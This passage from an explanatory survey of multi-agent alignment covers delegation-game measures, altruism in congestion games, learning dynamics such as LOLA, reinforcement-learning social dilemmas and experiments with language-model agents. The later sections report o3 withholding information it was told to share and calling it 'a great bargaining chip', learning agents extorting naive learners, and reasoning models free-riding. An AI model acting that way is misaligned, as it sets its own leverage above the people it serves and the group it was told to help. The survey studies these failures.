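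Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten, or adding 5 to each, changes none of its choices, so the method first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale. In the experiments, this means subtracting each set's average payoff and dividing by the overall size of the deviations from it. The score is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled sets. It is 1 for identical preferences, about 0.29 for unrelated ones, and 0 for exactly opposite ones.

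Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own goal, given what the others do. If an agent's possible responses have payoffs from 0 to 10 and it gets 9, its capability is 0.9.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff for the group. It equals 1 minus the agents' average distance from that imaginary agent, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more.

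Collective capability measures how far the group gets on a scale from its worst equilibrium (0) to its highest possible total (1). For agents that make mistakes, the scale starts at the worst outcome consistent with their individual skill. Any means of cooperation counts, including promises, communication and laws.

Under a simpler distance that gives round numbers, the first car scores 1/3 for alignment with its passenger, the second scores 5/6 with its own, and the cars score 1/3 for alignment with each other. Each car responds perfectly to what the other does, so each has an individual capability of 1. Their collective capability is 0 because they end up at their worst equilibrium.

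### Perfect service and a bad result

Making every agent loyal and skilful is not enough. Suppose two people each ask an AI assistant to book a repair from a small pool of appointments. An assistant can book one slot, or hold several in case its principal's plans change. Each assistant has exactly the same payoffs as its principal:

| | Assistant 2 books one slot | Assistant 2 holds several |
|---|---|---|
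| **Assistant 1 books one slot** | 95, 95 | 0, 100 |
| **Assistant 1 holds several** | 100, 0 | 5, 5 |

An assistant's own principal gets 5 more if the assistant holds several slots, whatever the other assistant does. Both assistants therefore hold several, and each principal gets 5 instead of 95. Individual alignment and capability are both 1, so no improvement in either could help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such a game can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs.

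The two assistants' goals differ a good deal, with a collective alignment of about 0.26, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a better result either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of dollars, from 1 to 100 in one version. If the claims match, the airline pays them. If they differ, it pays both travellers the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $1 for the other.

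The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 3, and their collective alignment is 0.94. If both claim 100, both get 100. But either could get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other's best reply would then be 98, and so on down to 1. If both claim 1, a traveller who raised their claim alone would get nothing. Both claiming 1 is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each traveller with 99 less than if both had claimed 100.

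Reducing the bonus brings the travellers' goals closer together but has no effect on this loss until the bonus falls below 1. Undercutting by a dollar then no longer earns a traveller more, so both claiming 100 becomes an equilibrium. Both claiming 1 also remains an equilibrium, so the travellers now have a coordination problem.

High collective alignment guarantees that a good outcome exists, but not that the agents will reach it. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as collective alignment approaches 1, the best achievable average payoff approaches what the agents would average if each got its favourite outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, the first figure is 100 and the second is 101.

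### A limit on the principals' loss

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible average. The loss is at most the sum of four terms:

| Source of loss | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Agents' goals differ from their principals' | (4K/n)·Σ Mi(1 − IAi) |
| Individual mistakes | r(w0 − wε) |
| Failure to cooperate | r(1 − CC)(w* − w0) |
| Poor calibration | R |

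Here n is the number of principals, IAi is the alignment of agent i with its principal, Mi is how much that principal's payoffs vary, and K is a constant that depends on the measure of distance. CC is collective capability. The agents' average payoff is w* at its highest, w0 at their worst equilibrium, and wε at the worst outcome their individual mistakes allow. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.

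Calibration matters because agents may give some principals more weight than others. Suppose two loyal agents can get their principals either 6 each, or 8 for the first and 1 for the second. If the first agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's, the agents' payoffs total 66 under the first option and 81 under the second. Agents that cooperate perfectly choose the second, which gives the principals a total of 9 instead of 12. Perfect alignment and capability rule out a jointly bad outcome, but they don't rule out a low total for the principals.

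The term for mistakes can also be large. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any rate of individual error, however small, there is a game in which that much error can take the group from the best possible outcome almost to the worst.

To see how principals fare on average, they generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth from 0 to 1, using 25 games at each step. For each game, they found the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities and averaged the principals' payoffs. The average rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the bound was looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

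In a random game, closer goals usually help. But random payoffs probably create few traps like the traveller's dilemma, and the agents in these simulations did not learn or negotiate. Part of the result also follows from the definitions, since collective capability measures the agents' payoffs.

### When agents care about each other

Another way to reduce goal mismatch is to give each agent a stake in the others' results. In a standard model, an agent with altruism α minimises

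(1 − α)·(own cost) + α·(total cost of all agents).

An agent with α = 0 is selfish. If every agent has α = 1, they all have the same goal of minimizing total cost. Some learning algorithms, such as D3C, mix agents' losses in a similar way.

In 2010, Caragiannis and co-authors studied the effect on congestion games, in which a finite number of agents share resources such as roads or servers. When delays rise linearly with use and all agents are equally altruistic, the price of anarchy is

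(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The bound is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 for full altruists, so more altruism makes the worst case worse. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) extended the bound to agents that are still learning but have no regret, and gave a small example that reaches it.

In a version of that example, three agents each have a slow server and a fast one. The wait on a slow server is 1.5 minutes for each agent using it, and on a fast one 1 minute, so two agents sharing a slow server each wait 3 minutes. An agent can either use its own two servers or borrow both of the other agents' slow servers and one of their fast ones. Agent 1 can borrow agent 2's fast server, agent 2 can borrow agent 3's, and agent 3 can borrow agent 1's.

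If all three use their own servers, each needs 2.5 minutes. If all three borrow, each needs 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Starting from there, one agent has this choice:

| | Its own time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep borrowing** | 7 | 21 |
| **Return to its own servers** | 6.5 | 21.5 |

A selfish agent returns to its own servers because this saves it half a minute. The other two then save even more by doing the same, and all three end up at 2.5 minutes. A full altruist keeps borrowing, because returning alone would add a total of one minute to the other two agents' times. Three agents that all want the lowest total time can therefore remain at 7 minutes each, as can any agents with α above 0.5.

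Chen and colleagues explain that an altruist considers the effects a change of plan may have on many other agents, which makes additional outcomes stable, some bad and some good. The best equilibrium has a total cost of at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, so with full altruism (α = 1) at least one equilibrium is optimal.

The damage has no upper limit when agents share fixed costs. Suppose ten agents split the bill for a service that costs 100, although an equally good one costs 1. A selfish agent would switch and pay 1 instead of 10, but a full altruist would stay, because the other nine would still be paying for the old service and the total would rise to 101.

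These are coordination failures, and agents can escape them by deciding together. If two of the three altruists returned to their own servers simultaneously, the total time would fall from 21 to 17. In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) calculated bounds for altruists that choose in groups and found that the worst-case guarantee improves as the groups get larger. They also note that when agents decide separately, even the best-designed individual goals can only reduce the price of anarchy in linear congestion games to about 2.01. Changing agents' goals without letting them coordinate therefore leaves much of the worst-case loss.

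### Where altruism does help

Altruism works better when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. If delays are linear and all drivers are equally altruistic, Chen and colleagues bound the price of anarchy at 4/(3 + 2α − α²). This bound falls from 1.33 for selfish drivers to 1.07 at α = 0.5 and 1 at full altruism. Even modest altruism helps when delays rise steeply. The price of anarchy then has no upper limit for selfish drivers, but under mild conditions on the delays it is at most 1/α for altruists, or 2 when α = 0.5.

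Altruism is less reliable when it varies between drivers. In some networks the price of anarchy has no upper limit when a few drivers are selfish, even if the great majority are full altruists. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) examines when adding altruists to a selfish population is certain to reduce congestion, focusing on the network shapes that rule out Braess's paradox.

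The price of anarchy describes the worst game in a family, and the worst game may be different at each level of altruism. So even if the price of anarchy rises with altruism, this does not show that agents in any particular system would do worse if they became more altruistic. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, instead follows a single game as altruism changes. In congestion games where each user has a negligible effect on congestion, more altruism never lowers welfare at equilibrium. The same holds when a finite number of users can split their traffic between routes and costs are linear. When a finite number of users must each choose a single route, more altruism can lower welfare.

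The outcome also depends on how the agents start. If the three agents with servers start out selfish, they use their own servers and have no reason to stop as they become more altruistic. They get stuck borrowing only if they are already borrowing when they become altruistic. An operator who wants altruistic agents could therefore reduce the risk by getting them to a good outcome before making them altruistic.

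### Applying the measures to real agents

All these results assume that the payoffs are known, and many assume that payoffs can be compared between agents. An agent's choices can show how it ranks outcomes, but not whether its gain is larger than someone else's loss. That comparison is necessary for the collective measures and any total loss, but not for individual alignment and capability. Minutes of delay or sums of money can provide a common unit, but there may be no such unit for the preferences of two AI assistants.

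Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate their measures from samples of outcomes with known payoffs, using 100 random games with about 10 to 10,000 outcomes each. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and an observer may never see the alternatives. The method also requires watching the agents alone and together, and it gives only upper limits on their capability.

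Even an accurate score can be misleading. The traveller's dilemma scores 0.94 because the measure averages over all 10,000 pairs of claims, but agents undercut each other for a gain of one dollar at each step. Predicting what agents will do requires knowing what each could gain by changing its choice, as well as how similar their goals are overall.

Some newer measures are designed for narrower settings. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user, Alice, who relies on several AI systems whose goals differ from hers. The experiments varied the number of systems from one to five or six and compared each group's misalignment score with Alice's lowest payoff at any equilibrium. This payoff fell roughly linearly as misalignment rose. It sometimes matched the theoretical minimum but was usually higher. This is good evidence that closer goals help Alice in this setting, but it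 doesn't cover what the systems lose to one another.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) studies participants who train a shared model and may manipulate the metrics used to reward them. Its "price of gaming" is the share of welfare lost compared with honest participation. It ranges from 0 to nearly 1, where almost all welfare is lost. The paper proves that making the rules harder to manipulate lowers the upper bound on this loss.

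Delegation games give each principal a separate agent, but many people often share one AI model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares a model trained on human feedback with the model that would maximize its users' total welfare. Each person's gain or loss depends on how their preferences line up with the difference between the two models. Total welfare can't be higher with the trained model, but people whose preferences run against that difference are better off with the trained model. If there are any such people, the result is inefficient but not worse for everyone.

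## Simulations with learning algorithms

Most of the theory so far starts from agents that have already reached an equilibrium. AI models get their behaviour from training, which makes many small adjustments to lower a loss. When several agents train side by side, their adjustments interact, and they may reach a good equilibrium, a bad one or none. Researchers can study this by setting the payoffs, letting simulated agents learn, and recording what happens.

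### Learning with more than one loss

The basic training method is gradient descent, in which an agent measures the slope of its loss and takes a step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If an agent trains alone and its steps are small enough, its loss falls every time, so it can never return to an earlier point. With two agents, each one's step also changes the other's loss, so neither loss has to fall.

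In the room with two controllers, learning does settle, but at the bad equilibrium. The slope that each controller follows is also the slope of a single function,

P = (u1 + u2)² + c(u1² + u2²) − 4u1 + 4u2,

so the two controllers together go downhill on P. They stop at its lowest point, which is the equilibrium. With c = 0.1 and both controllers off at the start, P falls from 0 to −80 while each controller's loss rises from 4 to 44. Game theorists call a function like P a potential. It explains why learning settles, but a low potential doesn't mean low losses.

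Many games have no potential. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give a very simple example, in which agent 1 controls x, agent 2 controls y, and

L1 = xy and L2 = −xy.

If the agents start at x = 1 and y = 0, agent 2 can lower its loss by raising y. Once y is positive, agent 1 lowers x. When x drops below zero, agent 2 starts lowering y. The agents circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever. x² + y² stays constant if their steps are infinitely small, but grows with steps of any finite size.

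Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, showed how to separate the circling from the downhill motion. In one of their examples, the losses are

L1 = ½x² + 10xy and L2 = ½y² − 10xy.

The method starts from a table of how each agent's slope changes when either variable rises by 1:

| | x rises by 1 | y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slope of L1 in x** | 1 | 10 |
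| **Slope of L2 in y** | −10 | 1 |

Any such table is the sum of a symmetric part, in which the two off-diagonal entries are equal, and an antisymmetric part, in which they are opposite and the diagonal is zero. Here the symmetric part contains only the two 1s, which pull the agents straight towards (0, 0), and the antisymmetric part contains the 10 and −10, which turn them around it. A game whose table is symmetric at every point has a potential. Agents with identical losses have a symmetric table, so this kind of circling can only arise when goals differ.

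The result depends on the learning rate η. Each step multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by the square root of (1 − η)² + 100η²:

| Learning rate | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | shrinks by 0.5 percent |
| 0.032 | grows by 2 percent |
| 0.1 | grows by 35 percent |

Each agent's loss is 0 at the equilibrium, but over a full turn of the spiral it averages about a quarter of the squared distance from the equilibrium. When the spiral widens, both agents' average losses therefore grow. The agents turn because their goals differ, but they would still reach the equilibrium if they took smaller steps.

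To fix this, Balduzzi and colleagues add a correction, computed from the antisymmetric part, to each agent's step. In this example, giving the correction a weight of 0.1 changes the pull from 1 to 11 and the turning from 10 to 9. At a learning rate of 0.032, the distance then shrinks by 29 percent per step. But the correction can make an agent raise its own loss. They accept this because they mainly want to train sets of neural networks that belong to one system, such as a network that generates images and another trained to detect fakes. Agents working for different principals would have less reason to adopt the correction.

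### No method settles in every game

Letcher (2020) proved in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* that no reasonable correction can solve the problem completely. A learning method is reasonable in this sense if it stops only where every agent's slope in its own variables is zero, and if it avoids strict maxima, where every agent could lower its loss by moving away.

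Letcher then constructed a smooth game for two agents whose only critical point is a strict maximum. Both losses rise without limit far from that point, so the agents can't do well by drifting away. Any method therefore drives both losses to infinity, stops at the maximum, stops at another point where an agent could still improve, or keeps moving forever. A single continuous loss that rises without limit in every direction must have a lowest point, so this can't happen with one loss.

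Adding a good stopping point to a game doesn't necessarily help. Letcher showed that the set of starting points that lead to it can be so small that agents starting at random almost never reach it. In another game, which is zero-sum, a wide range of existing methods, including the correction described above, cycle when their learning rates are small.

These are specially constructed games, and Letcher leaves open whether large practical systems behave the same way. But *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found a similar limit for a different class of learners, which don't know each other's payoffs but keep extra internal variables, such as a running record of past trends. It shows that no single rule of this type reaches the equilibrium in every game whose only equilibrium requires random choices.

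### When agents do better by not settling

Failing to reach an equilibrium is only a problem if the equilibrium is worth reaching. Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, describe a game in which learners do much better by never settling. Three players sit in a ring, and each chooses heads or tails. A player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the player before them:

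| | Previous player chooses heads | Previous player chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Choose tails** | 9 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads one time in ten and has an expected payoff of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Kleinberg and colleagues studied players who gradually shift towards whichever choice currently has the higher payoff. Unless they all start with the same probabilities, they end up cycling through six outcomes, and their total payoff approaches 10, the highest possible. If the payoff of 9 is replaced by M, the total is 3M/(M + 1) at the equilibrium and approaches M + 1 under learning.

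The gain in welfare isn't shared equally at any given moment. In each of the six outcomes, one player gets 9, another gets 1 and the third gets nothing, which is less than the 0.9 each player would expect at the equilibrium. All three gain over time only if each of them gets the high payoff often enough.

Later papers identify broader conditions under which cycling does not harm welfare. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) shows that, in a class of games played around a ring with two choices per player, average welfare under a standard learning rule is at least as high as at the worst equilibrium. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) proves that if players have no regret and their average behaviour over time converges to an equilibrium, welfare is at least as high as at that equilibrium. Cycling can still produce lower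 welfare than a good equilibrium, as it did for Roughgarden's four players.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, explain part of this pattern. They study mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random, and a form of stability that holds for a broad class of learning rules. If an equilibrium is stable in this sense throughout its neighbourhood, no small joint change can make every player better off. Learners that drift away from a mixed equilibrium may therefore be leaving a bad outcome. The theorem doesn't apply to equilibria in which every player has one clearly best choice, such as both players confessing in the prisoner's dilemma. Learners can settle at those equilibria even when they are jointly bad.

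The guarantee also leaves out any part of a player's payoff that the player cannot influence, including some important externalities, because that part has no effect on learning. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Both choosing at random is a stable equilibrium, with an average payoff of 0. Now suppose each player also loses 5 whenever the other shows heads. Neither can influence this loss, so they learn exactly as before, but each now averages −2.5. The equilibrium is just as stable, but both players would do better if they always showed tails, which would give them 1 and −1.

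Cycling is common enough that recent work treats it as a normal result of learning. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) lists many theoretical and experimental examples. A researcher who wants to predict how well a group of learners will do may therefore need to follow their whole path as well as find the equilibria.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

The games above have simple moves and known formulas. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind began to study social dilemmas in small video games, using agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes.

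Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two games for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 each and reappear after a delay. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting someone earns nothing directly, but removing them leaves more apples for the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

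Each player was a separate small neural network that learned only from its own rewards. After 40 million steps of training, players in Gathering often fired at each other if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the opponent for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more if the bonus for a joint catch was larger or if wolves could share in it from further away.

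Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other to estimate a payoff table. In Gathering, most of the settings that produced a social dilemma had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and some versions of Wolfpack did too. But larger networks made players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming at a moving opponent in Gathering is harder than picking apples, while hunting together in Wolfpack is harder than hunting alone. So whether more capable agents cooperate more can depend on which behaviour is harder, even if the payoff tables look the same.

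### A shared resource

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, let twelve agents harvest apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. At each step, an empty spot had a 10 percent chance of regrowing an apple if more than four apples remained close to it, a 1 percent chance if one or two did, and no chance if none did. The agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps.

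At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. They then learned to find and harvest them faster, and after about 900 rounds of training they began to strip the map bare. Although each agent had become better at harvesting, at the lowest point the group collected less than half as many apples per round as it had when moving at random.

After about 1,500 rounds, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to show restraint. This left fewer of them harvesting at any time, so the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the round, but an agent training alone on a smaller map learned to harvest sustainably.

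In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the others exhausted most of the remaining map. Walls that made territories easier to defend also made the results more unequal.

Shooting wasn't an efficient solution either. Late in training, an agent always did better with a policy that used the beam, so in equilibrium they all used it. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents didn't use it. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could not bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, all of which people do when they share a resource.

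### Learning that anticipates other learners

The agents in these experiments treat one another as part of the environment. They don't take into account that the others are also learning, or that their own behaviour affects what the others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes both into account.

Suppose agent 1 controls x1 and agent 2 controls x2. A naive learner takes a step of −δ·∂L1/∂x1, where δ is its learning rate, and treats x2 as fixed. LOLA changes this in four steps.

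1. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's next step, assuming that agent 2 is a naive learner with learning rate η. The prediction is −η·∂L2/∂x2.
2. It estimates its own loss after that step, which is approximately L1 − η·(∂L2/∂x2)·(∂L1/∂x2).
3. It works out how this estimate would change if it changed x1. The prediction depends on x1, so the result includes an extra term. (LOLA treats the last factor, ∂L1/∂x2, as fixed.)
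4. It moves downhill on the estimate:

Δx1 = −δ·∂L1/∂x1 + δη·(∂L1/∂x2)·(∂²L2/∂x1∂x2)

The extra term multiplies the externality of agent 2's action on agent 1 by the effect of agent 1's action on agent 2's slope, which determines the direction in which agent 2 learns. Agent 1 can therefore steer agent 2's learning in a direction that suits agent 1. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

In the room, each controller would take into account that extra heating leads to extra cooling. With c = 0.1 and η = 0.25, the controllers would settle at efforts of 10 and −10 instead of 20 and −20, and each would lose 14 instead of 44. With η = 0.5, both would switch off and each lose 4. With η = 1, they would react so strongly to their predictions that they would never settle.

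Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. A policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. In 50 training runs, naive learners almost always learned to defect and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. They mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

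A separate comparison matched the two kinds of learner against each other:

| Players | Score of player 1 | Score of player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Each player does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whatever the other does. A naive learner also scores higher against a LOLA learner than against another naive learner, though lower than its LOLA opponent. An agent that went a level further and assumed its opponent was a LOLA learner gained nothing. When it played a LOLA learner, both scored slightly worse than two LOLA learners would.

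The method also worked in a more complex game with red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took whatever they could reach. LOLA learners chose their own colour about 80 percent of the time, or about 60 percent if they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

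*COLA* (2022) analyses a basic inconsistency in LOLA. Each LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two of them meet. At the resting point with efforts of 10 and −10, for example, the first controller predicts that the second is about to cool by another half a degree, but it never does. This point also isn't an equilibrium, since either controller could lower its loss by changing only its own effort. Stopping there helps them in the room, but the same inconsistency can make LOLA learners miss good equilibria in other games.

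### Which learners cooperate with which

Agents can also escape mutual defection if one of them has a different aim. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied a repeated game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Of 100,000 simulated pairs of selfish learners that started from random strategies, about 6 percent ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection.

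They then replaced one of the two with a learner that aims for a high total payoff when the players' payoffs are about equal and for a smaller gap when they aren't. Most pairs now ended up cooperating, although the other learner was still selfish. The fairer learner cooperates occasionally at first, then learns to cooperate only under certain conditions, which makes cooperation profitable for its opponent. Its fairness goal protects it from the exploitation that a learner aiming only for a high total would risk.

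This doesn't work in every game. In the stag hunt, even two of these learners can get stuck hunting hare, because neither can raise the total by changing strategy alone. McAvoy and colleagues also let players change their learning rule based on the payoffs it earned. Selfish learning lost out in many of the classic games when players changed their learning rule much less often than their strategies, but it had the advantage when they changed both at a similar rate.

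*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) kept the agents selfish but gave some of them a long memory. A naive learner plays a batch of games in parallel, updates its policy and starts again. A learning-aware agent remembers the earlier games, so it can see how the other agent changes between updates. Its training credits each action with the rewards that follow in the same game and with the average reward in all later games of the batch, because the naive learner's next update affects all those later games. Unlike LOLA, this method doesn't need the other agent's parameters or a formula for how that agent learns.

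Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, pushing them to cooperate while giving less in return. When two extortionate agents met and continued to learn, they became cooperative. But a group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Cooperation emerged in groups that also contained naive learners, because the learning-aware agents could detect that their actions changed how those learners behaved.

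The same analysis helps explain LOLA's success. LOLA learners cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but with many steps, each tried to extort the other and both scored poorly. Looking further ahead can therefore make a group worse off, even if it would help one agent facing a naive opponent.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a two-player game in which apples grow more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Players earn nothing directly for cleaning the river, so each would rather leave it to the other. Learning-aware agents from mixed groups earned more than agents trained with earlier methods. They shared the cleaning more equally and attacked each other less.

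### How far the results carry over

Simulations can show cause and effect because the researcher controls the payoffs and can change one thing at a time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners scored 0.98 per round below mutual cooperation, and LOLA learners only 0.06 below it. With the same payoffs, changing the learning rule removed about 94 percent of the loss. Differing goals made mutual defection possible, but the agents didn't need to share a goal to avoid it. No learning rule would have helped selfish agents in a single round.

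A simulation can't show whether deployed agents face payoffs like these. The researcher chose how many apples would grow back and how much a betrayal would reduce payoffs, and in a deployed system someone would have to measure the equivalent. A payoff table also wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, since larger networks can have opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack even when both games have the same type of table. A prediction would also require knowing how the agents learn, what they can observe about one another, and how hard it is for them to learn to cooperate.

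## Language-model agents in games with stated payoffs

Unlike the learners in the previous section, which got all their behaviour from the game, language models already have habits from training on human text. Researchers usually describe the payoffs to them in words. Since the researchers set the payoffs, they can calculate the best outcome for the group and measure how far the agents fall short of it. They can also choose payoffs that give no agent a reason to work against the others, and see how much of the shortfall remains.

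### Helping at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had what. Requesting and sending information were free, and senders kept their own copy. A completed task earned its agent $10,000, but every agent had instructions in its prompt to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

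Sending information never lowers the sender's own revenue, so the game is not a social dilemma. A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task immediately completes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 161 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 3.4 per agent, compared with about 20.4 per agent for the simple program.

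To find out why, they automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the agents still had to decide whether to send what others asked for, so a shortfall would point to a failure to cooperate. With automatic answers, every request succeeded, so a shortfall would point to a lack of skill in requesting and submitting. The results, as percentages of perfect play, were:

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
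|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini had the skill to do well but withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, which answered only 60 percent of requests when nothing was automated. Of the private notes it wrote before acting, 39 percent mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no notes of this kind.

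The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weak. It answered 95 percent of requests when nothing was automated, and only 0.1 percent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. When requests were automatic, its output fell from 50 percent of perfect play to 17 percent, which unwillingness to help doesn't explain. In that condition it also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. It may have coped badly with the large number of requests.

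Yadav and colleagues then tried two small changes. One added explicit steps to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The other paid the sender $1,000 for each piece. GPT-5-mini went from 79 tasks to 157 with the steps and 137 with the payment. o3 went from 34 to 63 with the steps and 100 with the payment, and was the only one of the eight models to gain more from the payment. For the other models, not knowing clearly what to do seems to have mattered at least as much as lacking an incentive.

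A third change hid the other agents' revenues, public messages and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-5-mini completed 49 percent more tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer, perhaps because it had used that information to coordinate.

All ten agents had the same stated goal, yet most groups achieved less than half of what was possible. Poor results in a game with conflicting payoffs therefore don't show on their own that the conflict caused them. A researcher also needs to know how the same models do without the conflict.

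### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In a public goods game, every contribution benefits the whole group, but each member gains by keeping their own money and sharing in what the others give (free-riding). *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. Before contributing, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. The game multiplied a group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members, so with all seven in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, an agent could spend one token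 to give another agent one token or to take three away. Agents received another 20 tokens for this stage, so each would get 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices at 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
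| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3. Most figures are averages of five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each.

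These two groups of models differ in much more than reasoning. The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini allow a closer comparison, because only the amount of reasoning changes. At higher settings the agents contributed more, the opposite of the overall pattern. But their payoffs fell, probably because they used punishment more often relative to rewards, and each punishment destroys four tokens.

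*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 25 models and 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In these games, turning on extended reasoning made almost no difference to how often two of the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 percent without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with it and 28.5 percent without.

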